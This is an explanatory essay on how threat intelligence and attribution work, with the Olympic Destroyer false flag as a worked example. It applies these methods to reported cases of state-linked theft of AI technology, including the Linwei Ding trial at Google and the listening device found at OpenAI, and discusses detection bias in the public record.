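# Threat intelligence on state-linked theft and misuse of AI, and its use in threat models

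## How threat intelligence, attribution and threat models work

Threat intelligence is analysed information about who attacks computer systems, what the attackers want, what they can do and how they work. Security firms, companies that run large online services and government agencies produce it and use it to decide which attacks to prepare for. Some of it covers how states and groups linked to them try to steal artificial intelligence (AI) technology, including model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Threat intelligence also covers how such states and groups use AI systems, often through ordinary customer accounts, to help them spy on and attack others.

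A defender uses this information to build a threat model, which states which attackers, goals and routes a system must withstand and which it need not. An AI company that expects only criminals will concentrate on payment data and stolen passwords, while one that expects a foreign intelligence service must also consider bribed employees, compromised suppliers and intruders who wait for months. Preparing for an intelligence service costs far more, so the quality of the evidence for that threat matters. Much of that evidence depends on attribution, a judgement about who carried out or ordered an operation, given with a stated level of confidence. Analysts developed attribution methods well before the AI cases, while investigating two decades of ordinary espionage and sabotage.

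### The intelligence cycle and its sources

Intelligence work runs in a cycle that starts with a question from someone who has to make a decision. Collectors gather relevant material, and analysts test competing explanations against it and share the result with people who can act on it. Those people then report back on what helped, what proved wrong and what they need to know next. Suppose the head of security at an AI company asks whether a foreign service is likely to recruit one of the company's engineers. Analysts might find the answer in court records of earlier recruitments, but not in logs of failed log-ins. If the answer is yes, the company changes what it monitors, which produces material for the next round. Teams that start without a question tend to collect whatever is easiest, usually long lists of technical traces.

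Incident response gives investigators the closest view of an intrusion, because the victim lets them examine the machines that the intruder entered. After an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, analysts from the Russian security firm Kaspersky reported on their research site, Securelist, that they had administrator access to an affected server in a hotel in Pyeongchang county. Such access shows a great deal about one machine but little about the rest of the operation. Network telemetry, the records of connections that security products and network operators gather across many customers, shows more of the operation but less about each machine. Analysts can also take apart a sample of malicious software (malware) to learn how it works and sometimes how its author built it.

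*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) points out that an attacker who rents a server, rather than hijacking one, may leave registration details and logs with the company that rents it out. An AI provider may hold similar records, as well as logs of what the customer asked the model to do. Court files add names and dates, but prosecutors choose what to include to support a charge and hold much back. The May 2014 US indictment of five Chinese military officers for hacking described six victim organisations and what the intruders took from them, but it gave less forensic detail than the security firm Mandiant had published about the same unit 15 months earlier.

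Governments can draw on sources that private companies seldom have, however skilled their staff. Clark and Oleson (2018), in a survey of the intelligence disciplines, count human sources, intercepted signals and overhead imagery among the traditional ones, and most of what these produce stays classified. Rid and Buchanan use the intelligence agencies' term "aperture" for the range of sources available to an investigation. Their example is MOONLIGHT MAZE, a set of intrusions into US defence, energy and space agencies that came to light in 1998. Investigators began with digital traces, then added intercepts, human sources and past imagery of suspected buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. They could attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only because they had this wider material.

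### From indicators to clusters

The smallest unit of threat intelligence is the indicator of compromise, a technical trace of an attack that others can search for, such as an internet address, a domain name or a file's hash (a short code computed from the file's contents). Indicators are easy to share but soon stop being useful. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) explains why using the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. File hashes are at the base because each identifies one exact file, so a trivial change to the file makes the hash useless. Addresses and domain names come next, followed by artefacts on networks and machines, then tools. At the top are tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), an attacker's habitual ways of working. These last longest because changing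 them can mean devising a whole new plan of attack, but they are harder to diagnose and less precise. As a rough guide to the proportions, AlienVault, an open sharing community, held about 5.5 million file hashes of the most common type, about 27,000 malware families and 631 groups in January 2023.

An indicator without context is of little use for defence, as Paine and colleagues also stress. Before deciding whether to log or block traffic to an address, a defender needs to know which attacker used it, for what and when. A server that once carried an attack may belong to an innocent owner who still uses it. Defenders therefore retire indicators as they age. Finding one indicator often starts an inquiry that turns up others.

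Security teams need a common vocabulary to compare TTPs. The usual one is ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Dataminr's *The Importance of the Diamond Model for Cyber Threat Intelligence* dates it to 2013. ATT&CK classifies behaviour by tactic, the attacker's immediate aim (such as getting a first foothold or stealing passwords), and by technique, the way of achieving that aim. Each technique has a number, a description and a list of groups that researchers have seen using it. A security team can compare its own alarms with the catalogue to see which behaviour it would miss. A matching technique is weak evidence of who the attacker is, since dozens of groups may use it.

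To connect one incident with another, analysts often use the Diamond Model, which Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, wrote for the US Department of Defense. Its basic unit is the event, a single step in an intrusion, and every event has four corners: an *adversary* uses a *capability* over some *infrastructure* against a *victim*. Formally an event is a list of pairs, each joining a fact to the analyst's confidence in it:

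E = ⟨(adversary, c₁), (capability, c₂), (infrastructure, c₃), (victim, c₄), …⟩

The list also includes the time, the phase of the attack, the result, the direction, the method and the resources that the step required. Most entries start out blank, often including the adversary's. Analysts fill them in by moving along the edges of the diamond. For example, they recover malware from a victim's machine, trace it to the server that controlled it, and use records of that server to find other victims.

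A thread is a series of events that follow one another in a single intrusion. Analysts group similar events and threads from different intrusions when they judge that the same operator was behind them. "The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis", by Caltagirone and colleagues, calls such a set an activity group, and many firms call it an activity cluster. Analysts choose features that suit the question they want to answer, weight each by importance on a scale up to 1, and group whatever matches closely enough. In the paper's worked example, 17 events and threads are compared for the same three-step process, a shared server address and an identical file fingerprint. This produces three groups and leaves two events and one thread ungrouped. A search for everything by the same malware author would need other features and could group the same events and threads differently.

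A cluster is useful even before anyone has named a state, because a defender can prepare for an operator's habits without knowing who employs the operator. But if an analyst adds an incident merely because it involved a publicly available tool or a shared hosting company, that incident's features become part of the cluster's definition and lead to more unrelated incidents being added. Caltagirone and colleagues therefore tell analysts to re-examine their clusters from time to time. Firms also see different victims and draw different boundaries between clusters, which is one reason a single Russian military unit has at least nine public names, including Sandworm, Telebots, Voodoo Bear and the catalogue number G0034.

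### Attribution

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin explains that attribution can mean identifying the machine that an attack came from, the person at the keyboard or the party ultimately responsible. A network administrator who wants to block traffic may need only the machine. A prosecutor needs the person, and a foreign minister needs the responsible party. Identifying that party is a legal and political judgement as well as a factual one. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* describes a scale from "behavioral attribution", which stays close to technical observations, to "primary attribution". On that view, everyone who sorts incidents into clusters is already doing attribution to some degree.

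Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three layers. On the technical layer, investigators use code, logs and network traffic to establish how the intrusion happened. On the operational layer, analysts combine those findings with other information to work out what kind of operation it was and what sort of organisation could have run it. On the strategic layer, senior analysts and officials judge who is responsible and why, and what to do about it. Work on each layer informs the others, and a political event can prompt a technical search as easily as the reverse. Uncertainty generally grows from the technical layer to the strategic one. An investigator may be able to prove which program wiped a disk, but the motive remains a hypothesis because code rarely reveals it.

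Most of the evidence consists of traces that people leave, and the simplest is their working hours. In the 2014 case, the Chinese officers' control servers checked for instructions only during Shanghai business hours and stopped at lunch. Another firm, CrowdStrike, placed a group in Russia because its members mostly built their software during the Russian working day. Language is another clue. When Kaspersky examined an espionage tool called Careto, it found Spanish settings on the developers' machines and slang that it thought a non-native speaker was unlikely to use. Rid and Buchanan warn that attackers can fake both kinds of trace fairly easily. Investigators use them to support conclusions they have other reasons to hold.

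Reused code and infrastructure are stronger evidence of who is behind an attack if they are rare. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and that researchers discovered in 2010, shared key modules with a later spying tool, Duqu. Outsiders had no access to the underlying code, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. Code that anyone can download doesn't support that inference. Even private code can mislead, since the firm FireEye found suppliers who equipped several affiliated groups with the same software. In such cases the shared code identifies the supplier, but different groups may be behind the attacks.

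An attacker's choice of target is evidence of its purpose. Credit card numbers suggest criminals, product designs suggest a competitor or a state engaged in economic espionage, and military plans suggest an intelligence agency. In 2014, researchers exposed an operation whose code contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". The target is less informative when AI technology is stolen, because a commercial rival and a government may want the same model weights, and a rival may act for a government. The preparation behind an attack can reveal more than the target, and preparation such as a test site is far harder to fake than another group's spelling. Stuxnet's builders needed detailed knowledge of one Iranian plant and, in all likelihood, centrifuges of the same type to test the code on, which ruled out nearly everyone.

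Intruders' mistakes have produced some of the best public evidence. In 2014 CrowdStrike used registration records to link the nickname "cpyy", found in a set of intrusions, to a man called Chen Ping. His online photo album then led the company to a building in Shanghai that housed a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find the case convincing, but note that FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into personas of this kind. They also warn that investigators can be misled by their own assumptions. In an invented example, Saudi officials find that local Shia activists attacked the national oil company and assume, without evidence, that Iran gave the order. The risk is greatest when the suspect is the one everybody expected, which in AI theft is often China. Interpreting nearly all of these traces also requires assuming that a person was at the keyboard, which is less safe to assume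 once an AI system carries out much of an operation.

### Planted evidence: Olympic Destroyer

Attackers also read attribution reports. On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, spectators could not print tickets and reporters lost Wi-Fi. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer, and within days they had several possible culprits.

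Talos, the threat intelligence group of the US company Cisco, considered who might be responsible. Olympic Destroyer looked for a file whose name resembled those used in a bank theft by the Lazarus Group, which the US government ties to North Korea, and it wiped large files in the same unusual way as a Lazarus tool. It shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a password-stealing tool of APT3, a group that researchers link to China, but that tool was derived from Mimikatz, a program that anyone can download. Its routine for generating encryption keys matched one that researchers had seen only in the malware of APT10, another group with suspected Chinese ties. It also resembled NotPetya, the malware that had spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017, and it loaded data structures from a well-known exploit but never used them. Talos concluded that the clues contradicted one another and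 that malware alone could not identify the attacker.

The most persuasive clue, which pointed to North Korea, was the Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's standard tools add to a program to list the tools and versions used to build it. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component was identical to the one in a Lazarus sample, but Kaspersky's analysts checked it against the rest of the file and found that somebody had copied it across. The header listed Visual Studio 6, which dates from the late 1990s, while the program referred to a Windows library that did not exist when that version came out, and its start-up code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010. Securelist also described a second version of the wiper, which the attackers apparently built in a hurry shortly after the attack on the hotels. Its header looked genuine, and Kaspersky's analysts thought the attackers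 had forgotten to forge it.

Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) reports a simpler mismatch from the same investigation. The North Korean attackers had always protected their malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, but the password for Olympic Destroyer was "123". A group's habits are harder to fake than a header, which took one copied block of data, because the forger would have had to know all the habits and keep to them.

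Proof that the clue was forged meant it no longer pointed to North Korea, but it did not show who was responsible. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* left attribution open, though it noted that the attackers' choice of a privacy service and a hosting company matched earlier behaviour by Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. Meanwhile, the Washington Post had reported that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, was responsible and had routed activity through North Korean addresses. In CyberScoop's *Winter Olympics hack shows how advanced groups can fake attribution*, security researchers said they did not know of the evidence about the addresses. The public and classified accounts differed, as one would expect when intelligence agencies and outside researchers have access to different evidence.

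Governments publicly attributed the attack in October 2020, 32 months after it happened. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) blamed GRU Unit 74455 and said the unit had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) accused two named officers of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. Prosecutors thanked South Korea, Ukraine, New Zealand and the UK's intelligence services for their help, as well as Google, Facebook, Twitter and Talos. Sofacy is a name for a different GRU unit, 26165, so the habits Kaspersky noticed had pointed to the right intelligence service but probably the wrong unit within it. That is a reasonably good result for this type of evidence, but it would not have been enough for an indictment.

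### Confidence and its wording

The British statement on the Olympics gives both a probability and a confidence level. The National Cyber Security Centre assessed "with high confidence" that the GRU unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible. The percentage is how likely the claim is to be true, while the confidence level describes how good the basis for that estimate is, meaning the quality and independence of the sources and the room for other explanations. An analyst can think a claim likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one untested informant, and readers who confuse the two measures will mistake such a tentative estimate for a firm one.

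Rid and Buchanan urge firms and governments to use words of probability, a practice they trace to Sherman Kent, a pioneer of US intelligence analysis. Governments seldom do so in public. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung compared several countries' statements in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* and found that only a few gave levels of confidence or likelihood. Companies vary in whether they give them, and the confidence they state may not apply to the question of who was responsible. Talos had "moderate confidence" that Olympic Destroyer was the malware used in the Olympic attack, which is a much smaller claim than naming its author.

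Publishing the evidence behind an attribution lets outsiders check it and add to it, and lets other defenders search their own networks for the same traces. But an agency that shows how it knows something may lose the source. When the evidence is withheld, readers have only the reputation of the accuser to go on. That is weak support when the accuser is a government with a grievance or a company accusing a competitor, and both occur in disputes over AI.

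### What "state-linked" can mean

Even a sound attribution to a person or company does not show how a state was involved. The Diamond Model distinguishes the operator, who carries out the intrusion, from the customer, who benefits from it. They may be the same body, or a payment may be their only connection. Four kinds of relationship recur, and each requires different evidence to establish.

A state-run actor is part of the government. Its members are officers or employees, like those of the two GRU units, and proof of their employment is most of the evidence needed to prove the link. A contracted actor is a company or individual that the state pays for work or access. The obvious evidence would be a contract, an invoice or internal messages. A directed actor takes instructions from the state but isn't paid by it, so investigators need evidence of the instructions. A tolerated actor works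 for itself, and the authorities know about it but leave it alone. Tolerance is the hardest to show because it consists of officials not acting.

Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. The UK government's 2026 announcement *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* accuses the cyber division of GRU Unit 29155 of working with criminals, including a company called IMPULS, to recruit hackers from Russian universities. That is a working relationship with a company, with or without a signed contract. The announcement also says that Russian intelligence agencies "tasked" criminals to collect intelligence, which is direction. It adds that Russia used passwords stolen with Lumma Stealer, a criminal tool, for espionage. By itself, that shows that a state benefited from a crime, but not that it ordered the crime or that the thieves knew who their customer was.

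The distinction matters in practice to those defending an AI company. A state's own unit may have access to the state's best tools and can pursue one target for years. A contractor may have several customers and may steal before it has found a buyer. A company that copies a rival's model for its own profit, in a country whose government tolerates the theft, may lose interest when copying is no longer profitable.

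### From intelligence to a threat model

Analysts commonly break a threat down into capability, intent and opportunity. Capability is what the attacker can do, given its people, money and tools. Intent is what the attacker wants and how badly. Opportunity is a usable route to the target, such as an exposed server, a careless supplier or an employee with debts. A threat requires all three. An intelligence service that could break into an AI laboratory but has no use for its models does not threaten the model weights, and neither does a rival that badly wants the weights but has no way to reach them.

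Capability, intent and opportunity rest on different kinds of evidence. Past operations show at least the minimum an attacker can do. Analysts infer intent from targets, official plans and sometimes intercepted orders, and it can change when policy does. Opportunity depends largely on the defender, who can study it directly and close some of the routes. A company can therefore learn a good deal from an attack on somebody else, because the attacker's skill and interest are still relevant, though the same route may not exist in its own systems.

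State actors have limits, and a threat model that ignores them will overstate what an attacker can do at once. Skilled staff are scarce, and they must divide their time between AI laboratories, foreign ministries, arms makers and, for Russia since 2022, a war. Large organisations also waste effort. Rid and Buchanan mention intruders who break into the same victim again after already succeeding, which may be a sign of confused tasking. Money constrains a major state less than a criminal, but the state must still budget for test equipment, purchased access and bribes.

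Tools constrain attackers because using a tool risks exposing it. A zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, loses much of its value once a defender notices it and the maker fixes it. An intelligence service with a stock of zero-days therefore has reason to try a stolen password first. Stuxnet contained four or five zero-days, an unprecedented number, which suggests that its developers valued the target highly. Publicity can make an attacker lose more than a single tool. Careto's operators dismantled their network within an hour of Kaspersky's report on it. After Mandiant exposed a Chinese military unit in February 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level for nearly 160.

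The political damage from being caught is harder to measure. Lin argues that deterrence in cyberspace is possible because attackers can never be sure of staying hidden. That works only if discovery has consequences. Rid and Buchanan foresaw that states might stop fearing exposure if the consequences stayed negligible. They describe one espionage group that responded to a public report by moving its servers to Hong Kong and continuing its operations. Indictments and sanctions penalize those exposed, though they may hardly affect officers who never travel abroad.

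Defenders can exploit these limits. Caltagirone and colleagues recommend measures that put little burden on the defender and a heavy one on the attacker, who may lose money and opportunities and have to retrain and rebuild. A laboratory may never be able to make theft impossible for a leading intelligence service, but it may be able to force the service to use its rarest tools and best people, and to accept a higher risk of discovery, for something it could get more easily another way.

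The public record is of limited help in deciding how much to spend on defence, because that depends on attackers nobody has seen. The strongest public attributions mostly rest on mistakes by the attackers, so careful operators are under-represented in the evidence. Known cases therefore show the minimum that states can do, and anyone writing a threat model has to decide how much more capability to defend against. In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, tried to make that judgement more systematic by ranking attackers and defences on matching scales.

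## Theft by insiders and intruders: the known cases, 2018 to 2026

Most of what the public knows about stolen AI technology comes from criminal cases against employees. One of the earliest concerned self-driving cars. In July 2018 FBI agents arrested Xiaolang Zhang, an Apple engineer, at San Jose airport as he was about to fly to China. Zhang had told his supervisor he was leaving to join XPeng, a Chinese electric-car start-up. The supervisor thought he was being evasive and called in Apple's security staff, who found a burst of downloads on his account and camera footage of him carrying equipment out of a laboratory. In 2022 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, though prosecutors never accused him of acting for the Chinese government.

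Prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of state-linked theft. His case is the best documented of its kind because his trial made his private messages and Google's security logs public, and a judge then ruled on whether the evidence connected him to a state.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges in March 2024, dates his first secret upload to 21 May 2022. Over the following year he moved 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. These described Google's own AI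 chips, its custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding took information about how to build the systems used to produce models, but no model weights.

Ding began copying in the month he first spoke to Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, reconstructed their dealings from the trial evidence. Yuan offered Ding the job of chief technology officer in June 2022, and in August he asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding put him off until after his return to China and remarked that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. They pitched a computing venture to several large Chinese investors in April 2023, but none put money in. Ding then left Rongshu, founded a company called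 Zhisuan and won a place in a Beijing start-up programme run by the investment firm MiraclePlus. Prosecutors said he got in partly by inventing a reference from a Google vice-president who had never met him.

Google's monitoring missed nearly all of this. A member of its security team testified that Ding's way of copying removed the labels that the monitoring software looked for. The volume of data also made detection harder. The software that tracks uploads and downloads records six million events a day, so if one in ten thousand set off an alarm, analysts would have 600 alarms to check every day. Ding had also left his badge with an intern, who swiped it at the office while he was in China. Google could have compared the badge records with the location of his laptop but did not.

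In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator questioned him by video call, without realising that he was in China, and Ding denied having another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and the investigator closed the case. Google reopened it at the end of the month only because somebody outside the company, whose identity is not public, reported that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but the testimony suggests that Google did not recognise it until it received the outside tip. The FBI searched Ding's house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

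### The espionage charges against Ding

Prosecutors eventually charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries a longer sentence and requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after deliberating for less than three hours.

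Most of the evidence of a link to the Chinese state came from the autumn of 2023. Ding had applied to a "talent plan" in Shanghai, a government-sponsored scheme to attract skilled people to China, and wrote that he would help the country reach an international level of computing infrastructure. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he also meant to help two state-controlled entities develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips. He had discussed a 10 million yuan investment with a state-owned company in Shanghai, and his slides listed a state-owned supercomputer maker as a prospective customer.

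Judge Vince Chhabria was not persuaded that this proved the charge. Prosecutors had told the jury that the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, months before Ding dealt with state bodies. At a hearing in June 2026, they argued that he could have had the plan from the start, and that his download of the same files to his own computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime. The judge replied that they had not presented the December theory to the jury. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government. The judge thought that by late 2023 Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

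Ding's clumsiness also helped him. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that even ineptitude can weaken proof that a defendant meant to benefit a government. Prosecutors also had no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anybody could rebuild Google's system from the files, although Ding had told investors that he could replicate and upgrade it.

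On this evidence, Ding stole on his own initiative, hoping the state would become his customer, and was not state-run, contracted or directed. The acquittal matters less to someone defending an AI company than it might seem, because a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a threat model can use probabilities. China's talent plans and state-owned buyers gave Ding a market to aim for, so nobody had to order him to steal. An employee like him can take as much as a recruited agent could, and investigators who look only for contact with an intelligence service will miss him.

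On 1 September the judge gave Ding a light sentence of a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing against the conviction.

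On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus funds and a firm that one of the funds owns. It acted under a 2023 law that covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of US trade secrets, so it did not need to show that the Chinese government was involved. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still describes Ding as convicted of economic espionage, although the judge had thrown out those convictions two months earlier. A count of state-linked thefts based on news reports is therefore likely to include this case.

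### Break-ins and attempted break-ins

Much less is public about attacks from outside. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the FBI or announce the breach. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and no outside investigator has published evidence for or against this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, responded with a memo to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

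The evidence for a Chinese connection is somewhat better in a case that the email security firm Proofpoint described in May 2024. Somebody had sent emails about an AI tool to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected with one leading US AI organisation. The emails carried SugarGh0st, a program that gives an intruder remote control of a computer. SugarGh0st is a customised version of an older tool that Chinese-speaking groups have often used, and Talos had earlier found signs of Chinese-speaking operators behind it. This evidence suggests that the operators speak Chinese, but does not show that they work for the Chinese government.

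Proofpoint gave the activity a temporary cluster name, UNK_SweetSpecter, and did not attribute it with high confidence to any state's objectives. It judged that the sender probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, given how few people received the emails and what they had in common. It also noted that Reuters had reported earlier the same month on US plans to restrict Chinese access to advanced models. The timing fits a Chinese motive but is weak evidence for one. Proofpoint did not report that the sender had obtained anything.

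Individual cases like these are weak evidence of how often states attack, so writers on AI security often turn to totals from security firms. CrowdStrike reported in June 2026 that China-linked groups carried out more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) summarises the findings and names five Chinese groups that attacked the technology sector more than any other industry.

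The 58 per cent is the Chinese share of the targeted intrusions against technology companies that CrowdStrike attributed to states. The count excludes ordinary crime and intrusions that CrowdStrike did not see, and it may miss those by states that concealed their involvement well. Technology companies are a far larger group than AI developers, and an intruder may enter one to read email, steal product designs or reach its customers. CrowdStrike lists access to customers among the likely motives, along with intellectual property and AI capabilities. The share would be the same even if all of the Chinese intrusions had been aimed at customers and none had touched an AI model.

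The figure is also a percentage rather than a count, so China's share would rise if Russian and North Korean groups attacked fewer technology companies, even if Chinese groups changed nothing. It covers only intrusions, so it leaves out an employee like Ding, who already had access, and customers who copy a model through its outputs. The figure is reasonable evidence that Chinese groups are the most active state-linked intruders in the sector, at least among the intrusions CrowdStrike sees, but it does not measure how many AI models anyone has stolen.

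### The listening device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans and contacts with governments. The device's contents were encrypted, and OpenAI worked out that it had been there for about two days.

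*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device in company conference* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press it had used its own AI models to find out what the device was and where it had come from. The suspect was Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked there since July 2025. Security cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there, and prosecutors later released a hidden-camera image that they say shows him checking the device. OpenAI fired him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. The company said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices around the building, but had seen no sign that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

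Prosecutors did not say in the complaint why Alfozan wanted the recordings. A few days later, they described his Saudi connections in a memo asking the court to keep him in custody. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), he had exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who told him about a new Saudi AI initiative and repeatedly tried to recruit him. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October and a list headed "Riyadh tasks", which included finding a flat. After his arrest, his wife left the country on a flight that a Saudi military official had allegedly booked and paid for.

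His lawyers say that the official is related to his wife by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage, adds that, according to the lawyers, she planned to return to support him. If the family connection is real, the booking is much weaker evidence of government involvement. But prosecutors also say that the Saudi government had paid for earlier tickets for her and the couple's son, which a family connection does not explain as easily.

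The messages can also be read in more than one way. They show somebody offering Alfozan a job, but the published extracts contain no request to record anyone. He may have acted on instructions that prosecutors have not found or have not disclosed, or he may have decided that inside knowledge would make him more valuable in Riyadh, much as Ding tried to sell his experience in Beijing. The correspondent's position matters because the royal family has thousands of members, many of whom hold no government post, but prosecutors have not named that person.

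Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and requires no link to a foreign state, so the charge leaves open whether he had one. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence both spoke of national security when they announced the arrest, and prosecutors have said that he could face "additional serious charges". In an earlier Saudi case, in 2019, the Justice Department charged two former Twitter employees and a third man with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia for passing information about users to representatives of the kingdom (US Department of Justice, *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*). It has brought no such charge against Alfozan.

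A judge first ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The decision concerned whether he would return to court, so the judge did not have to decide who, if anyone, had sent him. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Combs (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, that he had been released. For now, the case can fairly be described as an alleged insider operation with suggestive Saudi contacts and no proven direction by the Saudi state.

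### Palantir, Nvidia and applicants under false names

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a long Financial Times article from November 2026 that put the OpenAI case alongside others. These included the case of a Russian charged with stalking staff of Palantir, a US data-analysis company that works for armed forces and intelligence agencies, and an incident at Nvidia, the chipmaker whose processors train most large models. A stalking charge does not require prosecutors to prove that a state sent the accused or that anybody took technology. An incident at a chipmaker may concern chips or their export, neither of which gives a buyer a trained model. Both cases are reasons for companies to think about the safety of their staff and suppliers, but they do not add to the evidence of state-linked theft of AI models.

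Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a different route in the filing for its stock-market listing. It wrote that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on people after they joined. Companies list risks generously in such filings, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. But the remark about false identities deserves more weight than a general warning, because it describes something that has already happened and a company can be liable for false statements to investors.

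The statement omits how many applicants there were, who they worked for and whether any were hired. North Korea has for years placed remote IT workers in Western companies under borrowed identities, largely to earn wages for the state. Such an applicant would be state-linked but might have no interest in model weights. Once hired, though, they would have an employee's access, and the government could later decide to use it for theft.

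### Detection bias

None of these cases includes public evidence that a state has obtained the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). This absence is only weak evidence that no such theft has occurred, because a theft becomes public only if the victim notices it and someone discloses it.

A made-up example shows how much those two conditions can distort the record. Suppose insiders and skilled intruders each steal from AI companies ten times. Companies notice half of the insider thefts and one in twenty of the intrusions. Four in five of the noticed insider thefts reach a court, and one in five of the noticed intrusions becomes public. On average, the public would then learn of four insider thefts and a tenth of an intrusion (10 × 0.05 × 0.2). A reader of the court records would conclude that insiders committed nearly all the thefts, although intruders committed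 just as many.

The real rates of insider and intruder theft are unknown, but the known cases suggest that detection and disclosure both affect which thefts become public. Ding advertised his work at Google on a stage in Beijing, yet the company still needed a tip from outside. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who follows Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other thieves behave in similar ways but less blatantly. If Ding had kept quiet for one more week, he would have been in China with the files. OpenAI knew about the forum intrusion for over a year before the public did, and it became public only because people familiar with the matter talked to a newspaper reporter. Prosecuting an insider produces court records, but a company that finds an intruder's traces may have nobody to prosecute and good commercial reasons to say nothing.

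The known cases are also skewed because investigators find more wrongdoing among the people they watch most closely. Under the China Initiative, which the US government ended in 2022, prosecutors brought mostly unsuccessful cases against academics of Chinese origin. If a company scrutinises Chinese employees more than others, its list of suspects will be mostly Chinese whatever the true proportions, and the list will then seem to justify the scrutiny. The Alfozan case shows that a threat model built around one country can leave out others.

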